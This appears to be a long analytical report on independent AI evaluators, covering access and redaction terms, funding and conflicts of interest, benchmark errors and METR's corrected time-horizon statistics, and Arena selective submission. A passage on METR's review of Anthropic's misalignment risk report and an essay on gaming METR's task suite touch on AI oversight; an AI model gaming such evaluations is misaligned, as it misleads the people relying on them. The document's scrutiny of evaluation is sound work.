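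The letter gives AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations published by the Forum, as one example of how to make such conditions routine, and names METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, so readers can see what constrained it. If every evaluator did the same, readers could compare agreements without piecing them together from announcements and social media posts. A company could still offer poor terms, but it would have a harder time describing them as employee-like.

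### What Anthropic removed, and why companies set limits

METR's November report on Anthropic is the first substantial example of what the public gets from such deep access. The work began two months before Anthropic announced the October terms, so the report is not a clean test of them. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions.

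METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe because a clear description would have revealed what they hid. By contrast, none of the redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 affected its conclusions, according to a forum comment by METR's Sato. They covered material such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist.

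Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Although that category is narrow, it includes much of the best evidence in a report about what speeds up AI research. METR also notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment in interpreting the material, as well as its honesty.

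Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in the report. In reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepts that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work and calls it "a trade-off", which Anthropic continues to assess.

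Companies have reasonable grounds for limiting some of what evaluators can see and publish. Anthropic says that parts of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. It also wants AI development to slow down, so it can argue that publishing ways to speed up research would be dangerous. Redacting this information also protects its lead over competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

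Security is another concern, because secrets could leak from any organization with access. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents at its own organization that year. It believes the intruders reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. METR (2026) also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues who can catch a mistake.

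Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says, as OpenAI does, that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. This lack of agreed standards is a good reason to begin with a pilot, but a weaker reason for a company to write all the rules itself, since the Forum has already proposed some.

### Why access is not evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026), published less than two weeks after the September pledges, argues that letting evaluators into a company doesn't guarantee useful results. The promises of access therefore leave open how to get those results. An evaluator could work inside the company, attend every meeting, and still produce only a paragraph of reassurance. EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch, reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise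 and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that embedded evaluators should investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Much of the discussion about these evaluators assumes that they will verify companies' safety claims, but Cotra thinks most of those claims are too vague to confirm or refute. If evaluators published their evidence, outsiders would still have to trust that they were not lying, but could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. Outsiders could also tell which evaluators were good, which is hard when they see only a verdict.

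Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks a careful reader of METR's report on the Hugging Face accident can interpret its findings about as well as Cotra can. Six weeks later, redactions in the Anthropic report left readers far from able to do the same, although METR had seen much more of the company.

Cotra wants detailed reports partly so that competitors can copy each other's safety methods, since companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish, but Anthropic removes details because competitors might copy them. The conflict is smaller for something like a monitoring system, where a rival's improvement would make everyone safer, although publishing the system's weaknesses could help an attacker. It is much greater for evidence about how quickly AI is speeding up AI research, which forecasters and legislators want most and companies have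 the strongest commercial reasons to hide.

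## Funding and personal ties

Readers who can't see the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusion have to decide how far to trust the evaluator. They can fairly ask who funds it and whether its staff have spouses, friends or former colleagues at the company they are evaluating. Some evaluators now publish enough about their income and conflicts of interest to partly answer these questions.

### Where the money comes from

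An evaluator that takes a fee from the company it tests has a reason not to offend that company. If the company also picks the evaluator, the arrangement is called issuer-pays, a term from credit ratings, where borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe some less direct pressures. An assessor may come to rely on regular contracts from one company, hope for a job there, or own some of its shares. Shares are a particular problem in AI because some people with the right skills come from AI companies and usually can't sell their equity for some time.

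Free computing credits let an evaluator run a company's models without paying for them. AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, refuses cash from AI companies but accepts credits from six of them, according to MINT Research. An evaluator needs credits to test the company's own model, so credits for that purpose are hardly a gift. If the evaluator also uses them for its other research, the company is covering part of the evaluator's running costs and could withdraw that support.

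Donations avoid both problems, but donors have their own aims and investments. A donor who fears AI may prefer to support an evaluator that finds dangers, and an evaluator can depend on one donor as heavily as on one customer. Government institutes are publicly funded, but ministers set the institutes' priorities and may not want to embarrass a company they hope will invest in the country.

Sales to other clients make an evaluator less dependent on any one developer. Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analyzing how AI agents behave, and Apollo Research advertises a product called Watcher. A seller of oversight tools probably sells more when people worry about misbehaving agents, and if developers buy the tools, the seller also has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

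Funding and personal ties affect capability measurements and safety verdicts differently. A high capability score can please a donor worried about AI, an investor in AI and the developer selling the model, while a reassuring safety review pleases mainly the developer. A skeptical reader might therefore suspect the same organization of overstating a model's time horizon and understating its risks.

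### Epoch AI's donors and clients

Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor. It gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, more than it had given from 2022 to 2025 combined.

| Listed donations to Epoch AI since June 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, October 2026, general support | $22.7 million |
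| Coefficient Giving, April 2025, general support | $8.5 million |
| Coefficient Giving, seven other grants | $16.6 million |
| Seven other donors combined | $2.2 million |

Coefficient Giving therefore accounts for about 96% of the donations with a stated amount. Its share of Epoch AI's total income must be smaller, because the list gives no figure for a grant from Schmidt Sciences or for any of Epoch AI's paid work. Still, Epoch AI would have to shrink or find a new funder if Coefficient Giving stopped giving. The mapping study of system cards also found that a few funders support many of the evaluators across the field.

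Epoch AI's clients and collaborators include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as the EU AI Office, a British government department and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. In 2025 it evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, whose products also appear in its public rankings. That year it also worked with METR on a software engineering benchmark. Epoch AI says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit mainly on its public research. When choosing projects, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes.

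Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. This is meant to give it more money if AI booms, when its work would matter most. That is a sensible hedge for a research charity, but it gives Epoch AI a financial interest in the success of the industry it measures. Anthropic says that an independent evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it is evaluating. Epoch AI doesn't name the stocks it owns, so readers can't tell whether it meets that standard for a particular developer.

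### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI's best-known funding dispute concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI commissioned. The contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark, a record. Before the disclosure, outsiders thought the benchmark was independent, and some of the mathematicians who wrote its problems didn't know that OpenAI was paying.

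OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set of problems as a check. For interpreting the score, the access mattered more than the payment, because a company that has the answers could train on them by accident. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did so or that Epoch AI scored o3 generously, but readers couldn't weigh either possibility without knowing about the contract.

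Epoch AI has since committed to disclosing any research sponsorship and any data access agreement with industry, both of which it had left out in 2024. Readers can now check its list of collaborations before they rely on a score. The list includes OpenAI's part in developing FrontierMath and two further FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of the data. The benchmark also has other sponsors. Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 for improvements in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences supported a pilot with unsolved mathematical problems that December.

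### METR's rule about company money

METR depends on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and went toward methods for testing whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). Its other supporters include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months.

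The rule about employees may once have been looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder seems to describe an earlier policy that excluded senior decision-makers and limited the donations it covered to less than half of METR's funding.

METR accepts help in kind. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens, which are the units of text companies use to price model use. METR calls the free tokens "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. According to its founder's post, several companies provide free access even when METR isn't evaluating anything for them.

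Gyges objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and that METR could get many millions of dollars for its supply if it were dishonest enough to resell them. Gyges thinks that refusing cash while accepting tokens may be ethical but doesn't make METR independent. This is a fair description of income in kind, and METR would answer it better by publishing an estimate of the tokens' value. METR could probably now afford to buy many of the tokens it uses on released models. Donors can pay for such things too. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing. But no donor can buy access to an unreleased model, so METR would still need the companies' goodwill even if it paid for every token.

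### Spouses, colleagues and shared offices

In September 2026 Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face accident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. If he had joined earlier, the investigator would have had a personal stake in OpenAI's reputation during the investigation.

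METR disclosed other ties in a report that Gyges quotes. Some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a good test for such cases. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict of interest for people working on a risk assessment, and how those people contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would trust the assessment materially less. METR says it reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. The test's weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think.

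Funders have similar ties. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its team members are involved in organizations and communities that benefit from its grants, or have close personal ties to them.

### The case against the evaluators' independence

Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety and benchmarking groups are too closely tied to the leading companies, according to Curi. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers and treats AI risk as a major cause.

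These complaints imply opposite errors. An evaluator close to the companies might be too lenient, while one who came to the subject through fear of AI might find danger too readily. The first complaint is also awkward for the White House, which, Curi reports, favors industry self-policing, because Anthropic's own staff are even closer to the company than METR is.

Gyges has made the most detailed argument against METR, in response to Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and the accounting firm's managers could not have such ties either, because they control the accountant's career. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to disqualify itself under those rules. METR has also told the press that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic,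 the company it is supposed to watch, has thousands.

Gyges also links METR to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and several prominent METR employees used to work for Open Philanthropy. Gyges says METR seems to have mostly cut the financial tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a program at the research institute RAND that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

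If these ties influence METR, they might make it more lenient with Anthropic than with Anthropic's competitors. That would be harder to notice than general leniency, because METR could point to its tough reports on other companies.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, focuses on the whole network more than on individuals. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Evaluators are also linked to one another. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was earlier a founding advisor at Transluce, and both organizations are now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about an evaluator with similar ties to oil or tobacco companies, and applies METR's own test to the answer. On this view, the public may reasonably refuse to trust the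 arrangement even if the evaluators have good intentions.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard terms, AEF-1, are supposed to guard against such conflicts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the terms leave large gaps. Their employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman illustrates how serious these gaps could be with a hypothetical founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and leaves to start an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The sister then offers him a well-paid job while he is evaluating her company. Better rules could deal with most of these problems, but they would not remove another pressure Bak-Coleman lists, the evaluator's hope that the company will invite it back.

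### How the evaluators and companies reply

METR's main reply is that it takes no money from the companies. This sets it apart from most auditors, who depend on their clients' fees, and Gyges's evidence doesn't show otherwise. The RAND money came through two intermediaries, and $10 million is about a seventh of the commitments that METR reported for six months of 2026. The argument about Coefficient Giving applies more strongly to Epoch AI, which gets nearly all its listed donations from that one funder. But Epoch AI doesn't review companies' safety arguments as METR does, so a conflict there would cause a different kind of harm.

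Another reply is that METR discloses its ties. Gyges gives METR credit for this, since readers know about Constellation because METR told them. But disclosing a friendship doesn't remove it or tell readers how much to discount a finding. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. The review would cost little relative to METR's budget, and METR would no longer have to guess what a reasonable outsider would think.

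AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading labs are well suited to evaluating models. METR's founder writes in elizabethbarnes's quick takes that the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so METR needs staff who might otherwise work at those companies and has to compete with them for talent.

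The field's small size explains why METR can't hire only people with no ties to AI developers, but it doesn't excuse every tie. METR can hire someone from Anthropic but keep that person off its reviews of Anthropic for a year or two. It can also choose a lead investigator whose spouse has no connection with the company. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in the protocols for its four assessors, so at least one developer thinks such rules are workable in a field this small.

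### Accenture and Goodfire

Evaluators from outside this community have different conflicts of interest. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its models and test its safeguards, and that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for these evaluations and tests. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reported that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading.

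Anthropic will pay for the work directly. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies agreed that Accenture would train 30,000 consultants to help businesses adopt Claude (Constellation Research, 2025, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*). Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier.

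Accenture is less financially independent than METR by the tests that METR's critics apply. It takes a fee from Anthropic, the company it evaluates, and earns more when its clients adopt Anthropic's product. It also clearly fails the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. In October Anthropic said that independence includes not depending financially or operationally on the company being evaluated. Accenture could argue that it is too large to depend on any one customer, and its deal with OpenAI supports this. That protects it from pressure by Anthropic alone, but it still benefits when businesses believe that AI is safe to adopt.

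Accenture's staff may well have fewer friends at Anthropic than METR's staff do, and Accenture can hire far more people, which addresses Gyges's point about staffing. But Accenture is also Anthropic's commercial partner, so anyone choosing between the two would have to decide whether business ties or friendships are more likely to discourage an evaluator from reporting bad news.

Goodfire differs from the other three assessors because it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer creates the same kind of conflict of interest as a pending job offer, with far more money involved. Goodfire's technical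 work may be excellent and may make OpenAI safer, but outsiders should still treat Goodfire as a contractor that publishes some of its results, and rely on the other three assessors for a verdict on OpenAI.

### Whether a tie has changed a finding

A list of donors, spouses and former employers shows that ties exist, but not that they changed a finding. Evidence of that could be, for example, a draft that became milder after the company read it, or an evaluator consistently scoring its client's models higher than other testers did on the same tasks. The critics have produced no such evidence about METR or Epoch AI. This isn't very reassuring, because outsiders can't tell a softened finding from an honest one, and the people who could compare drafts work for the evaluator or the company.

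The best public evidence comes from METR's review of how Anthropic assessed misalignment risk in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its review of the text. They made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

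An evaluator protecting its friends would hardly have published that, so it is evidence against the crudest version of the charge, that METR simply tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. But this was one fairly lightweight review, and its authors knew about the veto while writing it, so they could have left something out before Anthropic saw a draft.

There is better evidence that funding influences what evaluators measure than that it changes their results. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build a hard mathematics benchmark that the whole field now uses. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centers. Both projects gave the public useful information, and neither required anyone to distort a result, but the funders helped decide which questions were answered.

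## How errors are found and corrected

Independent evaluators can still make mistakes. A question writer can get an answer wrong, a scoring program can reject good work, and a model can be trained on the test. An analyst can fit the wrong curve, or a company can submit many models and advertise only the best. Where the error enters largely determines who can notice it and how hard it is to fix.

### Wrong answers and broken tasks

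MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020, was for years the usual way to compare language models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. Leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

If the answer key to a 50-question test contains one wrong answer, a model that solves that question correctly loses two percentage points. Someone who rechecks the answers marked wrong may catch the error. But if the model makes the same mistake as the question writer, its answer is marked correct and nobody has a reason to recheck it.

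Broken scoring did more damage to SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix 500 real problems from open-source software projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after people had checked the problems, and companies widely used it to report progress in programming. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that everyone switch to another benchmark.

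OpenAI had become suspicious of SWE-bench Verified because the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. According to the Chinese edition of its statement, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), it audited the problems models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of 138 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Even if every other problem is sound, a model that always writes correct code might score only about 84%, barely above the record at the time. Some of the other problems may have tests that accept bad code, which an audit of failures would miss.

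SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, was no better. OpenAI audited it and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Careful evaluators also make errors in their tasks. METR changed or removed 40% of its original tasks in its January 2026 revision, though not all of them because of errors.

### Training on the test, or close to it

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. The problems come from public code, so a company can train on them without meaning to. This also makes results on the broken tests harder to interpret, because if a test rejects most correct solutions, a model that passes it may have memorized the original fix. Correcting a test doesn't undo that memorization, so evaluators have to write new problems.

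METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum essay from December 2025, argues that this is not enough. The leading models had horizons between one and four hours during 2025, and the essay counts only 14 tasks of that length in METR's original suite. Descriptions of the tasks were public, and most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A company could buy practice problems on the same topics, and passing one or two more of the 14 tasks would noticeably lengthen its model's horizon.

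Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result shows how much can depend on a few tasks. The model passed roughly 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it passed none of the six tasks that take two to four hours. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and according to the essay, Anthropic may have been careful about training models in hacking.

*How to game the METR plot* doesn't accuse any company of deliberately training for the graph. Companies already want models that are good at programming and security, so they may improve their METR results without trying to. The tasks would then measure a real improvement, but it might not extend to other work. One of the original METR paper's authors replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of his own list of problems with the measure. Another reply accepted that current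 measurements are noisy and easy to game, but pointed out that six years of earlier results and similar trends in other datasets also support the exponential trend.

### METR's regularization mistake

METR's best-documented error was in its statistics. The curve it fits to each model's results has two parameters, the horizon and a slope. Until 3 March 2026, METR also penalized steep slopes. It chose the parameters that maximized:

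10 × (how well the curve fits the results) − slope²

The log-likelihood measures fit and is higher when the curve makes the actual results more probable. Statisticians use penalties, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise. METR's penalty pushed the slope toward zero without good reason, which made every curve slightly too flat.

Flattening the curve lengthens the 50% horizon for strong models and shortens it for weak ones. The penalty applies only to the slope, so the fitted curve must still predict the correct total number of passes. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a flatter curve predicts fewer passes on them, so the fit compensates by shifting the whole curve toward longer tasks. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon. A flatter curve predicts too many passes on them, so the fit shifts the curve toward shorter tasks.

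The table illustrates the size of the effect using a hypothetical test with six tasks, lasting 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 minutes. The slope falls from 0.6 to 0.5 while the predicted number of passes stays the same.

| Invented model | 50% horizon, before and after flattening | 80% horizon, before and after flattening |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 min → 1.7 min | 24 s → 15 s |
| Middling | 32 min → 32 min | 6.5 min → 4.7 min |
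| Strong | 8.5 h → 10.2 h | 103 min → 89 min |

The real mistake followed the same pattern, lengthening the 50% horizons of strong models, shortening those of weak ones and generally lowering 80% horizons. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Older models' 50% horizons changed less, although some of their 80% horizons changed more. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, fell 17%, from about 14.5 hours to 12. METR left the penalty in its code but changed the 10 in the formula to 100,000, which makes it too small to matter.

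The wrong figure for Opus 4.6 stood for 11 days, but the mistake was probably about a year old. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that METR had varied several modelling choices, including regularization, and that the trend was not sensitive to them. That may well have been true then, when the best models were further from the end of the task suite. The regularization penalty distorted models' horizons more as they improved, so the 2025 check could not show that the method was still reliable in 2026.

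### Other modelling choices

After finding one mistake, METR looked for other parts of the analysis that could change its results. It found several reasonable choices that would have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 by more than the mistake did.

| Analysis | Opus 4.6, 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Before the correction | about 14 h 30 min |
| After the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
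| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Good evidence supports using one slope for all models. METR repeatedly left out a family of tasks, fitted each type of curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The curves with a common slope predicted best. Some regularization would therefore have helped if it had pulled each slope toward the average instead of toward zero.

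The adjustment for task lengths is much less certain. When measurements are noisy, the tasks listed as longest tend to be those whose lengths METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models near the end of the suite. METR can't remove this noise, so it added more, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backward to estimate the result with no noise. For the leading models, it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

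All these results are within METR's published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, though the last one is only just inside it. But most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon, so 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low for these tasks. Many of them also raise the 80% horizon. METR warns that the two horizons are not fully independent, because its curve has too few parameters to fit them separately.

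The March analysis still treats the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR can't use better statistics to determine how a model would do on tasks the model has never tried.

### What outside analysts found

Several outsiders have used METR's data to test whether its conclusions depend on its choice of curve. Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull survival curve, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. Failing a task counts as a death, and longer tasks give the model more chances to fail. METR also tried Hamilton's curve and found that it predicted unseen results about as well as METR's original curve. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* used a method that doesn't assume an S-shaped curve and still found that time horizons double roughly every four months.

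*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a larger change to METR's method, which treats tasks of the same length as equally hard. The reanalysis estimates a separate difficulty for each task, as exam boards do for questions, and fits all the models and tasks together. Its doubling time of 4.3 months matches METR's, but several other growth curves, including one on which ability levels off, fit the data equally well. If growth stays exponential, the average forecast for a one-month horizon is September 2028. If growth accelerates quadratically, the forecast is November 2027. If ability levels off, the horizon almost never reaches one month.

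This criticism is hard to answer with more careful curve fitting, because the curves fit past results about equally well but give different forecasts. One METR author thought that results going back to 2019 would rule out some of the curves. The reanalysis then added the older data, and there was still little difference in how well the curves fit.

The essay's other main claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, has held up less well. A model might pass 80% of the time on a two-hour task of average difficulty, but less often on a two-hour task picked at random, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. The essay argued that METR had measured success on tasks of average difficulty, when people usually want to know about tasks picked at random. METR staff replied that they fit their curve to all the tasks at each length, so it already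 reflects much of the variation in difficulty. For the newest model in the analysis, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the essay estimated about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 5 minutes for tasks picked at random.

The essay's author conceded having misdescribed METR's method but did not accept that it measures success on a random task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested that the essay's figures were so short because it treated guessed task lengths as if METR had timed them, so errors in the guesses looked like differences in difficulty. The essay's author found this plausible. The exchange did not settle the correct 80% horizon, but it showed that better data on how long people take is needed.

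### Selective submission to Arena

A company can also mislead people with accurate scores. Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, lets developers test unreleased models on its site anonymously. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

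The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than 30%. Developers can use this data to train models to suit voters' tastes. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had both the expertise to investigate it and an interest in the result.

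Arena replied that the study contained factual errors. It said its policy on testing before release had been public since March 2024, and that it published scores only for the models companies released. New votes after a release should gradually remove any effect of luck on the score, but a company that tests more versions can still choose the one voters like best.

Arena had already dealt with a related problem that month. Meta had advertised a high ranking for an unreleased version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. Arena added the released version, which ranked much lower, and updated its policies. After the study, Arena said it would change how it chooses which models to show voters, but it would not publish scores for unreleased models. Companies have continued to test models anonymously. In August 2025, for example, Google tested an image model on Arena under the name nano-banana before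 revealing that the model was its own.

### What makes an error fixable

METR could correct its regularization mistake without rerunning any models, because it had kept the results and only had to refit the curves. Outsiders could test its other choices because it publishes its code and data. In December 2025, commenters on *How to game the METR plot* asked for more recent data, and METR supplied it within about six weeks.

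Broken tasks take more work to fix, since the evaluator has to rerun the models, and some may no longer be available. For its January revision, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. The public data also leave out individual human times, giving only an average for each task, so *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* had to treat the averages as exact and warns that its intervals are too narrow.

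Finding errors also requires someone with a reason to look for them. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after scores stalled, and researchers with a stake in Arena's rankings examined Arena. Companies have less reason to investigate an error that makes their models look better. METR's correction is encouraging because METR announced it even though it made METR's own most striking result less impressive.

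### Where the corrected number went

METR described its correction less clearly in some places than in others. The update log on its results page records the correction in one line, without the old or new figures. The *Progress Report* (2026) lists "a modelling error correction" among METR's publications but doesn't give its size there.

The new figure for Opus 4.6 spread quickly. Cotra, who works at METR, used 12 hours in a forecast published two days after the correction. An article by Lee on 2 April also gave 12 hours, but it quoted METR's Joel Becker putting the estimate at "I think, 14 and a half hours". Becker may have spoken before the correction. A reader who noticed both numbers could easily take the difference for ordinary uncertainty, especially as Becker was explaining how much a single task could change the result.

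The text accompanying Epoch AI's chart of METR's horizons doesn't mention the correction. Someone who downloaded the old numbers in February would have to compare them with the current ones to find the change. The old figure probably did little harm to forecasts, since 14.5 hours is only about a quarter of a doubling above 12, or roughly a month of progress at recent rates.

Epoch AI handled SWE-bench Verified more clearly. Its page for the benchmark now labels it "Flawed", so anyone who looks up a score there also sees the warning. But readers of older work that used the benchmark do not see it. In its March 2025 paper, METR used SWE-bench Verified to check whether its trend held on other tasks, and found an even faster doubling time of about 70 days. METR suggested that the human time estimates for the easier problems might be too low. Models' exposure to the answers could be another reason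 for the faster doubling time, so the result now supports METR's trend less strongly than it did in 2025.

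## When evaluators disagree

Two evaluators can publish different findings about a model even if neither has made a mistake. They may have run the same test under different conditions, or used different tests for what they both call the same ability. They may also have read the same evidence and disagreed about how much it proves. It helps to know which of these happened, because testers can often explain a gap between two scores by rerunning the test under agreed conditions, but a rerun won't settle a disagreement about how much the evidence proves.

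### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, and 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard harness. ARC-AGI-3, the newest of ARC Prize's reasoning tests, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported the perfect score, and Mowshowitz quoted the 70.3% from ARC Prize in a November review of the model.

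ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference using the model's predecessor. Under the standard harness, the model gets all the information it needs to solve a game, but it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the older parts of a long conversation.

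Suppose on move 20 the model works out that a switch turns a bridge, after rejecting two other explanations. Its notes may mention the switch but not the rejected explanations. If the bridge jams on move 80, the model may waste moves retesting those explanations. That lowers its score even if it finishes the game, because ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs.

| Reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
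|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

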